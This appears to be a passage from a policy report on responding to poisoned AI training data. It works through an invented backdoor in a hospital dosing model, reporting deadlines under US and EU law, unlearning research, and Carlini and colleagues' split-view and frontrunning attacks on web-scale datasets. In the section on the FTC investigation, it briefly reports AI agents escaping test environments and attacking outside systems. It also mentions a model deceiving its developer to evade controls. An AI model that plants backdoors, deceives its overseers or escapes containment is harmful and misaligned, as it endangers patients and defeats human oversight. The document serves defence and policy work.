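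Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident that must be reported. Three are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The fourth is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury. Poisoning might qualify as unauthorised modification, because the attacker's records change the weights. But the developer ran the training that changed them, and could argue that nobody modified the weights without permission.

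New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version covered only disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. For poisoning, the shorter deadline matters less than the definition, which would leave out most backdoors that developers find before they cause harm.

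### Backdoors that haven't hurt anyone

If another developer trained on the same 250 records and nobody typed the trigger into its product until 2029, a law that requires reports only after harm would produce none for three years. More developers could download the dataset in that time. Even then, a hospital might treat the first wrong dose as an ordinary mistake by the model. The provider would report an injury without mentioning poisoning, and the regulator would have no reason to contact the dataset host.

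Lawmakers in other fields deal with this by asking for reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The AI Act's definition leaves them out, as does CIRCIA's exclusion of events that "imminently, but not actually" put a system at risk. If the company had caught the poisoned records before training, neither law would have required it to report them.

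A dormant backdoor, which a model has learned but nobody has triggered, is a less obvious near miss. It hasn't caused harm, but the attack has succeeded because the attacker now controls part of what the model does. That could already be an incident under a law that covers integrity. NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and perhaps CIRCIA are therefore more useful for dormant backdoors than the AI Act, even though only the AI Act names data poisoning.

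NIS2 also lets organisations report true near misses voluntarily. Hennis found three mentions of near misses in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, developers should consider near misses when they assess risks and update their own documents, but they don't have to report each one. The reporting rules in California and New York cover one kind of event even if it has caused no harm: a model deceiving its developer. A backdoor that an attacker designed to fool the developer's monitoring might just qualify.

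Medical device law has the broadest existing reporting requirements. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The EU's device rules cover incidents that might have led to serious harm. Neither mentions poisoning, but recommending the same drug dose for every patient would be such a malfunction, whatever the cause.

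### The deadlines in the invented incident

The table applies these rules as they stood in early December 2026. It assumes one of the company's customers is a hospital in France, so the European rules apply. The last column assumes that a patient has been seriously injured or killed after the poisoned model recommended a wrong dose. Several entries depend on how a regulator would interpret a definition that nobody has yet tested on poisoned data.

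| Who reports, and under which law | Poison found before any harm | After a patient is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal customer, to CISA | 1 hour after identifying a possible compromise | The same, if its own system may be affected |
| Company or US hospital, CIRCIA | No duty yet; perhaps 72 hours under the final rule | No duty yet; probably 72 hours under the final rule |
| Company, US medical device rules | Usually 30 days, if a repeat could seriously injure someone | Usually 30 days; the hospital has its own deadline of 10 working days |
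| Company, EU medical device rules | Up to 15 days, if the fault could have caused serious harm | 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Company, Cyber Resilience Act, if the product isn't a medical device | 24 hours, then 72 hours, if the incident is severe | The same |
| French hospital, NIS2 | 24 hours, then 72 hours, if considerable damage is possible; otherwise voluntary | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
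| Company, AI Act rules for high-risk systems | No duty | No duty before December 2027 or August 2028; then 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| Maker of the open-weight model, AI Act | No duty, because the original model is clean | No duty unless its own model contributed |
| Maker of the open-weight model, California and New York | No duty | No duty, because nobody altered the original weights |

The company may find it hard to say when a 72-hour period begins. The hospital's first odd answer gave the company little reason to believe that anyone had attacked the product. By Friday, December 4, when the company wrote its first report, it had confirmed the trigger and traced the likely cause. If CIRCIA were in force, a regulator could fairly say that the company reasonably believed by then that an incident had occurred, and the CIRCIA report would have been due on Monday. The company should record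 when it reached each conclusion, because it may have to defend that timing months later.

One injury could also require several reports with different definitions and deadlines. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a panel convened by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, heard that utilities face the same problem. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) notes that hospitals also have health privacy deadlines. However, a backdoor that only changes a model's answers may not expose any patient's data.

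### Whether to require more reports

Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that compulsory reporting should go much further and cover all incidents, however minor, as well as near misses (cited in Sidhu et al.). The best argument for this is that a group of incidents can be serious even if each one looks harmless. This is particularly true of poisoning, where an agency that received reports of one strange answer from each of ten hospitals might notice that the hospitals' AI products share a dataset.

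The record of voluntary sharing gives some support to the case for new reporting duties. No poisoning case is publicly known to have gone through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. Companies also have reasons to delay. OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki episode for weeks before the company commented publicly, according to a Reuters report that Hennis cites. But OpenAI was already subject to the AI Act at the time, which weakens the episode as evidence for new duties. A duty with no fixed deadline may not speed up reporting much.

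The Forum objects that compulsory reporting would make companies less candid with each other. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a broader duty could burden companies and authorities, especially if officials must read each report by hand. They also say it is unresolved whether the same failure in many deployments counts as one incident or many. A poisoned dataset could produce a separate report from every hospital that used a product trained on it, and CISA now has fewer people to read them.

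There is good evidence that compulsory reporting is burdensome, but very little that it makes companies less candid. CIRCIA would be the best test, but its reporting duty hasn't started, so nobody can compare voluntary sharing before and after. OpenAI's wiki report suggests that a legal duty can lead a company to disclose more than the law requires. The code of practice probably helped, because its signatories agree that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But OpenAI was reporting to a regulator under heavy public attention, so its report is weak evidence of what it would tell a competitor in private.

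In November the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners want it to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Regulators need to ask such questions, but this scrutiny could discourage other companies, and a small one may decide to say as little as possible. CIRCIA reduces this risk by limiting how regulators can use a company's report against it and by barring lawsuits over the report itself.

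A narrower duty would bring most of the benefit for poisoning. Lawmakers could require a report once a company has confirmed a backdoor in a product that other people use, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A trigger that works repeatedly on the product but not on a clean version would be enough to confirm one. Reporting odd answers and suspicious domains would stay voluntary. The agency receiving the reports would get few of them, nearly all worth reading, and could pass the name of the poisoned dataset to its host.

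A company could avoid such a rule by never running the test that confirms the backdoor, so the rule would also need to require companies to look for poisoning. Article 15 of the AI Act will impose something like that requirement on high-risk systems in Europe, but not before December 2027.

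## Responding together and warning those downstream

A reported backdoor stays in the product until somebody removes it. The company can repair its own model, but the dataset host has to deal with the poisoned data, and every other developer who trained on that data has to check their own products. The order of some steps also matters. For example, if the host deletes the bad records before anyone copies them, investigators lose evidence about who planted them.

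| Step | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preserve evidence | Company, hospital, host, site owner | Keep untouched copies of the model, records, conversations and access logs |
| 2. Freeze the dataset | Host | Stop downloads of the affected version and keep a sealed copy |
| 3. Restrict or roll back the model | Company and its customers | Turn off the dangerous function or return to an older version |
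| 4. Trace downstream models | Host and company | List who downloaded the data and who built on the resulting models |
| 5. Warn their owners | Host and company; CISA and the ISACs for people they can't reach | Send the dataset version, the hashes and a way to test for the backdoor |
| 6. Remove the data and repair | Host for the dataset, each developer for its own model | Release a clean version of the data, then retrain |
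| 7. Test again | Each developer, preferably with an outside tester | Check that the backdoor has gone and the model still works |
| 8. Publish | Host and company, after asking the FBI if it is investigating | Explain what happened and what others should check |

No one automatically leads a response that involves many developers. The simplest arrangement is for the host to coordinate work on the dataset while each developer runs its own repair.

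### Containing the damage

Before changing anything, the company should copy the model, its settings and the exact training data. If it also records a hash of each copy, it can later show that nobody altered the copies. This takes a few hours and costs little more than the storage.

The host should release the clean data under a new version number, such as 2.2, with a note about what changed. If it replaced the poisoned file but kept the old number, two developers could both have "version 2.1" when only one of them had the poisoned data.

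The company could block the trigger phrase to limit the harm, but that is unreliable because two of the three variants it tried also worked. Turning off dose recommendations is safer, and the hospitals' pharmacists can do that work by hand for a while. The company can also go back to an older version of its product. The poisoned pages show edits from March 13, 2026, so a model trained before then can't have learned from those edits. The older model still needs to be tested with the trigger, in case the attacker planted similar text elsewhere earlier. Hospitals that run the software on their own computers have to install the older version themselves, and the company should ask each of them to confirm that they have.

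### Finding the models that inherited the poison

The host's download log is the obvious place to start looking for those affected, but it leaves out many of them. Someone may have copied part of the dataset into a new one with a different name. Others may have fine-tuned a poisoned model or used its answers as training data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, model-generated lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German, so text from a poisoned product is suspect too.

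The host can search its other datasets for the hashes of the 248 known records, and for the domain in case someone has reformatted the text. Sites that host models often have a place to name the base model and the training data, but the uploader fills this in and may leave it blank.

A developer who gets a warning needs to know whether they used the affected version and whether their model misbehaves. The misbehavior is harder to detect without the trigger, but sending the trigger to hundreds of strangers would amount to publishing it. The host can first send everyone the version number and hashes, and the company can then give the trigger to developers who confirm that they trained a model on the data. A developer who doesn't want to deal with a competitor could ask CAISI or an independent tester to test the model.

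Repairs should start upstream. If a small firm retrains its product before its supplier has released a clean base model, it will have to retrain it again afterwards. The firm can restrict the product until the clean model is available.

### Why deleting the records doesn't repair the model

Deleting the poisoned records protects people who download the dataset later, but it doesn't repair a model that has already trained on them, because training stored their effect in the model's parameters. Many of those parameters also help produce ordinary answers, so developers can't simply remove the poison. The 2024 survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* notes that poison may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack.

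The surest repair is to return to a clean starting point and train again without the poison. This is fairly cheap for the company, because it has the original open-weight model and only needs to repeat the fine-tuning. A developer whose pre-training data was poisoned would have to repeat pre-training, the most expensive stage, and everything after it.

Even retraining fails if enough poison remains in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that unidentified poisoned records can put the trigger back into the new model. The company's filter missed two of the 250 records, but dropping everything from the domain removes those too. A second, undetected poisoned domain would be much more serious.

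Researchers have looked for ways to repair poisoned models with less computation than full retraining. This work is called machine unlearning, and it involves changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. Ideally, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the result matches a model retrained from scratch without that data. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where the defender has found only some of the poison. It reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method they built on.

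More recent results are less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers poisoned with either wrong labels or a small patch that acted as a trigger. Success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting, even though the experiments covered only the easy case, in which the model's owner has already identified the poisoned images. One method maintained the model's accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it had to forget 5,000.

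An image classifier also differs greatly from a language model that advises hospitals. For language models, the 2026 experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether more training on clean data is enough. This training removed most of the slant that Graf and colleagues planted but left Hu and colleagues' backdoor working. Neither team designed it as a repair, and a company that knows the trigger could use a more targeted method, such as training the model to answer correctly when the phrase appears. That might still leave variants of the trigger that the company hasn't thought of. A developer facing a very expensive retraining run might reasonably try these methods as a stopgap, but the company in the incident has little reason to.

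A developer has to test the model after any repair. The company's poisoned model gave bad answers to 91 of 100 questions containing the trigger. If the repaired model gives none on the same test, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 questions without a bad answer. The company should also try variants of the trigger and repeat its ordinary quality tests, since a repair can make the model worse at other tasks.

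### The 2023 warning about web-scale datasets

In one case, academic and industry researchers warned many dataset hosts at once that their data could be poisoned. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison large public datasets. The researchers did not poison any public data themselves.

In the first attack, which they called split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that a dataset still lists. The team checked ten image datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for $60 a year or less, at July 2023 prices. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

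To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

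The second attack was frontrunning, or editing a page just before a scheduled snapshot. English Wikipedia's snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a snapshot would reach a given article. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reversed it. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, the figure that the NSA's guidance cites. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

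The researchers told the people who could fix each problem and offered them specific defences.

| Who they approached | What they proposed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers of the ten image datasets | Publish a hash of every image | Six datasets did, including LAION-400M |
| Users of img2dataset, the most popular download tool | An option to check hashes, which the researchers wrote themselves | The tool gained the option |
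| Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | Copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot while editors review it | Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness; the study reports no change to the snapshots |

The change to the download tool may have been the most useful, because that tool accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Hashes help only if someone checks them, and nearly all the programs used to download two older face datasets ignored the hashes those datasets already had.

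Checking images against their original hashes can also discard many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Some users will leave the check off for that reason.

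The disclosure did not fix the problem for later datasets. A 2024 revision of the study lists three that appeared after its first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb, and none of them provided hashes. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners took up the advice to provide hashes, but the hosts of new datasets still have to act on it.

Carlini and colleagues also found that people rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets whole and more often used smaller collections drawn from them. This complicates tracing poisoned data, because a host that warns only its own downloaders would miss everyone who used one of the smaller collections.

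The researchers searched for signs that anyone had already used the first attack and found none. The only suspicious domain in one dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The dataset maintainers therefore only had to prevent future poisoning, while the company's partners in the invented incident also have to repair models.

### Practising the response

CISA ran two exercises with industry in 2024 to practise responding to AI security incidents. Microsoft hosted the first at its offices in Reston, Virginia, that June. According to CISA, the four-hour session included more than 50 experts from companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia and agencies such as the FBI and NSA. Robust Intelligence, whose technology chief, Hyrum Anderson, was one of Carlini's co-authors, also took part. CISA's announcement described the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled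 system, but the agency later listed the scenario among the exercise materials on its website.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise. AI companies and infrastructure operators used it to test a draft of CISA's AI playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists in total took part in the two exercises, CISA said when it released the final playbook.

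Clayton Romans, then a senior official at the JCDC, said the first exercise helped CISA find the right contacts in companies and helped companies find theirs in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

In *Thoughts*, his reflections on taking part in the exercise, Lucas was less sure that AI incidents are so different, and expected existing arrangements in fields such as health care and finance to adapt. He also thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve all at once, because cloud providers, security firms and government departments need different things from each other. He suggested starting with the specific information that each party lacks. That approach works well for poisoning because the host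 lacks the domain and the company lacks the download log, so each can ask for exactly what it needs.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, focused part of a larger exercise on data poisoning on February 11, 2025. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports 250 participants. In the scenario, described in ANSSI's *AI & Cyber*, a state-backed attacker breaks into an AI supplier's systems and poisons a model that analyses security video. The supplier sells the model to a fictional airport. The attacker then shows the cameras a symbol that triggers the poisoned model's backdoor, causing a false alarm that leads to an evacuation. Meanwhile, criminals unconnected to the attacker use a flaw in another of the supplier's products to steal data from a financial firm.

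This scenario is much closer to the invented incident because it has a supplier, a customer and a hidden trigger. The second attack is a realistic addition, since an obvious data leak could easily draw attention away from a model that is behaving oddly. But the attacker broke into the supplier, so the players didn't have to trace a public dataset through developers who had never heard of each other. CISA's list of participants in its first exercise also doesn't include Hugging Face or any similar dataset host.

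More recent exercises have focused on AI as a tool for attackers or defenders. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, based on a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. In April 2026, 14 technology executives joined an exercise at the Pentagon on using AI agents for cyber defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). An exercise on a poisoned public dataset would be cheap to run, needing only a host, two or three small developers, a hospital and someone from CISA.

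### When to warn

A warning that reaches hundreds of users may well reach the attacker too. The attacker can then use the backdoor while it still works, delete accounts or move to another domain, but can't remove the poison from models that have already learned it. The company should therefore turn off the dangerous function before it warns widely. Turning it off might justify delaying the warning by a day, but helping investigators identify the attacker wouldn't justify a month's delay while other hospitals use affected products.

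Waiting also lets the poisoned data spread. Carlini and colleagues counted at least 29 downloads a month of one popular dataset. At that rate, a two-week delay would add about 14 copies. The host can prevent this by pausing downloads without giving a reason. An attacker who is watching closely might notice, but datasets go offline for many ordinary reasons.

Investigators can also reveal themselves by visiting the suspicious website, because whoever controls a domain can log every visit, as Carlini and colleagues did with theirs. The company should work from the copies it already has and leave the live site to the FBI.

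Government secrecy causes a different problem. If an intelligence agency can't reveal how it knows about the domain, it may tell the company only to stop using it. The company then can't tell whether other domains are involved or whether its trained model is dangerous. It might also mistake the instruction for independent confirmation when the agency was reacting to the company's own report.

The company should follow such an instruction at once if doing so takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as dropping one domain's records. Before withdrawing a whole product, it should ask questions the agency may be able to answer without revealing a source, such as whether the dates matter, whether to check other domains, and whether removing the data is enough.

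Besides response playbooks, Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI labs. The intelligence would help large developers that have staff with security clearances. A small company or a volunteer-run dataset would probably still be told what to do but not why, so agencies also need to write unclassified versions.

### The first 30 days

In the invented incident, the hospital sends its odd answer on Monday, November 30, 2026. The response might then go as follows.

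| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The company saves copies of the model and its data. The hospital keeps the full conversation |
| 2 | The company reproduces the answer, finds similar wording in its data and privately asks the host about the domain. It tells customers to check all dose advice by hand |
| 3–4 | Screening and tests identify the trigger. The host pauses downloads of version 2.1 |
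| 5 | The company reports to CISA, then to its federal customer and the host. It turns off dose advice and starts retraining |
| 7 | An older version passes the trigger test, and customers begin switching to it |
| 8 | The host emails everyone it can identify who downloaded the data |
| 9 | The host posts a short public notice with the dataset's name, version and dates |
| 12 | The company sends CISA its remaining indicators, in case the 2015 Sharing Act expires that night |
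| 15 | The bad answer disappears from models retrained without the suspect domain, but not from those that lost 5,000 random records. The company updates its report |
| 19 | The repaired product passes 3,000 trigger tests, and hospital pharmacists start trying it |
| 23 | The host releases version 2.2. The company gives customers the repaired product |
| 30 | Two other developers are still repairing their models, so the company keeps the trigger private |

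The public notice comes well before the full account because the host can't reach everyone by email. Suppose its log shows 400 downloads of version 2.1 but contact details for only 150. 60 of those people have replied by day 30. Twelve of the 60 have trained a model on the data, three of the 12 have found the backdoor, and one of the three has withdrawn the model.

The other 340 downloads are still unaccounted for. Many were probably never used, as often happens with downloaded data, but the host can't tell which. It should leave the notice on the dataset's page permanently and repeat it wherever someone tries to download the old version. The company can publish the trigger once the last two developers have finished, so anyone who missed the emails can test their own model.

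## Why partners hold back and what the record shows

Within five days, the company in the invented incident told its customers, the dataset host and CISA what it knew. A real company might drop the 5,000 records, retrain its model and tell nobody. Its customers would still get a clean product, and it would avoid awkward questions from regulators and the press, but everyone else who had used the dataset would stay exposed.

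### What a report costs and who benefits

Suppose six developers belong to a sharing group and one of them finds a poisoned dataset. Reporting it leaves the finder 1 unit worse off and each of the other five 0.4 units better off. The others gain 5 × 0.4 = 2 units in total, so the group has a net gain of 1, but a finder that considers only its own interests will keep quiet. The other five would face the same choice, so the group might share nothing, even though every member would gain if they all shared. If each member found and reported one dataset, each would lose 1 unit from its own report and gain 2 from the others' reports.

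Gekker and colleagues warn that free-riding can undermine a sharing group, and they suggest fees, expected contributions or reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership. Such reciprocity can work well. Suppose the group expels anyone it catches withholding a report, and after each round there is a 90% chance that the group lasts for another. An expelled member then loses nine future rounds on average. If each round is worth as much to the member as it saves by withholding one report, it does better by sharing whenever the chance of getting caught is greater than one in nine.

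That calculation assumes every member finds poison in every round. If each finds some only once in ten rounds, membership is worth 0.1 a round, or 0.9 over nine rounds. A member that withholds a report then saves more than it could lose, even if the group always catches it. And the group often won't catch it, because a member withholding a report looks just like one that has found nothing.

The group can also lower the cost of reporting. Suppose the cost of 1 consists of 0.2 in staff time, 0.4 in damage to the finder's reputation and 0.4 in expected trouble with regulators. Anonymity might remove three quarters of the damage to reputation, and a safe harbour might remove the same share of the trouble with regulators.

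| | Staff time | Reputation | Regulators | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Anonymity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Safe harbour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Even with both protections, the finder loses 0.4 on each report, because neither gives it anything in return. But adding reciprocity can make sharing worthwhile even when poison is rare. Membership is then worth a tenth of (2 − 0.4), or 0.16 a round. Over nine rounds that is 1.44, compared with the 0.4 a member avoids losing by keeping quiet.

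Anonymity makes reciprocity harder to maintain because a group can't reward members it can't identify. A trusted party, such as the staff of an ISAC, has to keep track of who sent each report without telling the other members.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real finder often benefits directly from reporting. The company in the incident asked CISA whether anyone else had reported the domain. If the answer led it to a second poisoned domain, the report would have been worth making for that alone. Partnerships that answer their members' questions quickly should therefore receive more reports.

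### Why companies keep quiet

Every two years, inspectors general from several US departments review how the government shares cyber threat information. The latest review, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), includes the Justice Department's account of why companies hold back. Some think cooperating with law enforcement will bring trouble with regulators or hurt their business. Others worry that sharing could disrupt their operations or raise legal and competitive problems, including antitrust. The antitrust worry persists even though the 2015 Act has an antitrust exemption, so a legal protection may do little to encourage sharing if companies don't know about it or trust it.

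Reputational harm is a particular concern when companies report poisoning, because those that look hardest for it are the most likely to find it. A hospital that hears about a backdoor in one supplier's model might switch to a rival that trained on the same dataset and never checked for one. Hospitals could reduce this unfairness by asking every supplier which tests it has run, instead of avoiding the one that admitted a problem.

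A report can also help a developer's rivals. It may reveal which datasets the developer uses and how well it can detect poisoned data, and a rival's salesperson could easily quote the report to a customer.

Leaks are a more serious concern. Attackers would want to steal a sharing group's records because they could contain working triggers for products that nobody has repaired yet. Gekker and colleagues advise treating the sharing system as a high-value target. Members have some reason to ask how well the government protects what they send. The Washington Times (2024) attributed the troubles of CISA's main automated sharing programme partly to security concerns involving the agency. A sharing group can limit the damage from a leak by keeping domains and hashes in its shared database and sending triggers separately to the few people who need them.

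### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

AI companies have a recent, concrete reason to worry about regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and others in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

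On October 14, the FTC sent each of the two companies a document demand of more than 50 pages, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) quotes no other company by name, but an FTC spokesperson told Curi that people elsewhere in the industry had received similar demands.

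The companies' disclosures had been useful. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records in late July. Anthropic found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A good poisoning warning would similarly prompt other developers to look for a problem they didn't know they had.

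Meanwhile, the White House's task force on AI security told all AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force was responding to a disclosure in early October, when Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. It is unclear what legal force the instruction has, or whether it covers a model that someone else poisoned.

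The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs that task force, so a company could reasonably fear that whatever it tells the task force will reach the official who is investigating it. The task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" is unlikely to reduce that fear (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

This case is limited evidence about poisoning, since the publicly described incidents involved AI agents breaking into systems, not corrupted data. It is also hard to say that the companies' openness caused the investigation, because the FTC would probably have wanted to investigate the incidents however it had found out. The investigation didn't stop all disclosure, since Anthropic reported the visa applications eight days after the FTC confirmed the investigation. But those applications had gone to a government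 website, so the State Department might have found them anyway.

Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Its stock market filing also warns of "political backlash" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Still, a small company that has found a backdoor may well decide to say nothing after reading the news.

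The FTC could ease this fear without dropping its investigation by promising not to use a company's prompt, voluntary report of poisoned data as evidence against it. The agency could still act on customer complaints. The 2015 Sharing Act already limits how regulators use indicators that companies share with the government, but a small company would find a public promise easier to understand.

### Why agencies hold back

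Agencies often can't share a warning without risking a secret source. When they do share, secrecy can make the information hard to use. The Treasury told its inspector general that agencies often stripped out the context when they declassified a warning. CISA gave infrastructure companies 2,315 classified indicators in 2023 and none in 2024, according to DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). CISA had decided that the results didn't justify the cost in technology and staff.

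Intelligence about poisoned web data should be easier to declassify than most other intelligence. The pages are already public, so the sensitive part is usually how an agency came to suspect them. The agency could leave that out and still share the domain and the relevant dates.

Fairness between companies is another difficulty. An agency that warns only one developer may save it from wasting an expensive training run while its rivals train on the bad data. The agency may therefore wait until it can tell everyone, or rely on large companies whose staff already have security clearances. Small companies lose out in both cases. The simplest solution is to send the same unclassified warning to every known user of the dataset at the same time, with an exception only when one developer's customers are in immediate danger.

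Agencies may also distrust members with foreign owners, investors or staff. If a foreign government is responsible for the poisoning, it might be able to force a company under its control to hand over the group's warnings. But excluding every company with foreign links would leave out many developers who use the same public data. CISA's automated programme already includes foreign governments and companies, so agencies can share unclassified indicators with them. A group that shares warnings about poisoning could send domains and hashes to all its members and restrict evidence about the attacker to a smaller circle.

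### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties groups opposed the 2015 Sharing Act when Congress debated it because they feared that companies would give the government people's private data without a warrant. The Act lets agencies use what they receive for some purposes besides cyber security, including preventing deaths and investigating fraud or identity theft. People whose data is shared may never find out, and the Act's protection against lawsuits makes it harder for them to hold the company responsible.

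Poisoning reports could make this worse, since they can include patients' details and strangers' comments on politics or religion. Someone who posts false text on their own website as a lawful protest could end up in a government database of suspected attackers.

Supporters of sharing can point to a fairly good record. Companies have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat from what they share. Officials at all seven bodies in the joint review reported no known harm to privacy or civil liberties in 2023 and 2024. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall anyone using information shared under the Act as evidence in a criminal case, so there is little sign that police have used it to get around the usual limits on investigations.

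This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because it relies heavily on what officials told the auditors. The Justice Department doesn't count the cases in which investigators use shared information. People also can't complain about sharing they don't know about. An absence of complaints would mean more if auditors regularly checked a random sample of the reports for personal data.

The most convincing reply to privacy objections is that a group sharing information about poisoning hardly needs personal data, because its main indicators are domains and hashes. The group could refuse conversations and account names by default and delete reports after a fixed period. If the FBI needs to know who owns an account, it can ask a court.

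### Who decides what counts as poison

Partners can easily agree that 250 records teaching a model to recommend the wrong drug dose are poison, but propaganda, marketing and protest are harder to classify. All three can involve people deliberately publishing material to change what an AI system says, and a group that shares lists of bad websites has to decide which of them to include.

The Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation, consists of many websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that AI systems are part of the intended audience.

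Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network about 33% of the time when tested on them. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. 8% of the answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed.

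The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network was spreading, and it worded some of its questions to invite a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues mostly blamed "data voids", subjects on which there is so little reliable material that a chatbot's web search finds the network's pages instead. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

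How the claims reach the chatbot also matters, because a developer can block a site from live searches much more easily than it can undo training. A chatbot that links to one of the sites probably found it by searching, so the link isn't good evidence that anyone poisoned the training data.

A sharing group could reasonably list the network's domains because hundreds of sites copy the same material while posing as separate outlets. It shouldn't list a site merely for supporting Russia. More generally, members should describe what somebody did, such as hiding text from human readers, coordinating copies or pairing a phrase with an unrelated answer, and let each developer decide what to filter. The group should also give site owners a way to challenge a listing, because some of them will be victims or just unpopular.

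### Artists and activists who poison data on purpose

Some people poison data to stop AI companies from using their work without permission. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, changes an image in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. The model might, for example, learn to draw a cat when asked for a dog. The researchers wanted to make copying artists' work riskier than paying for it.

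Other activists, such as the organisers of Poison Fountain, want to make AI systems worse in general. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described this as both a protest and a real security concern, and warned of collateral damage. Activists can't choose which models learn from the bad data, so faulty code meant for a large AI company could just as easily end up in a small hospital supplier's product.

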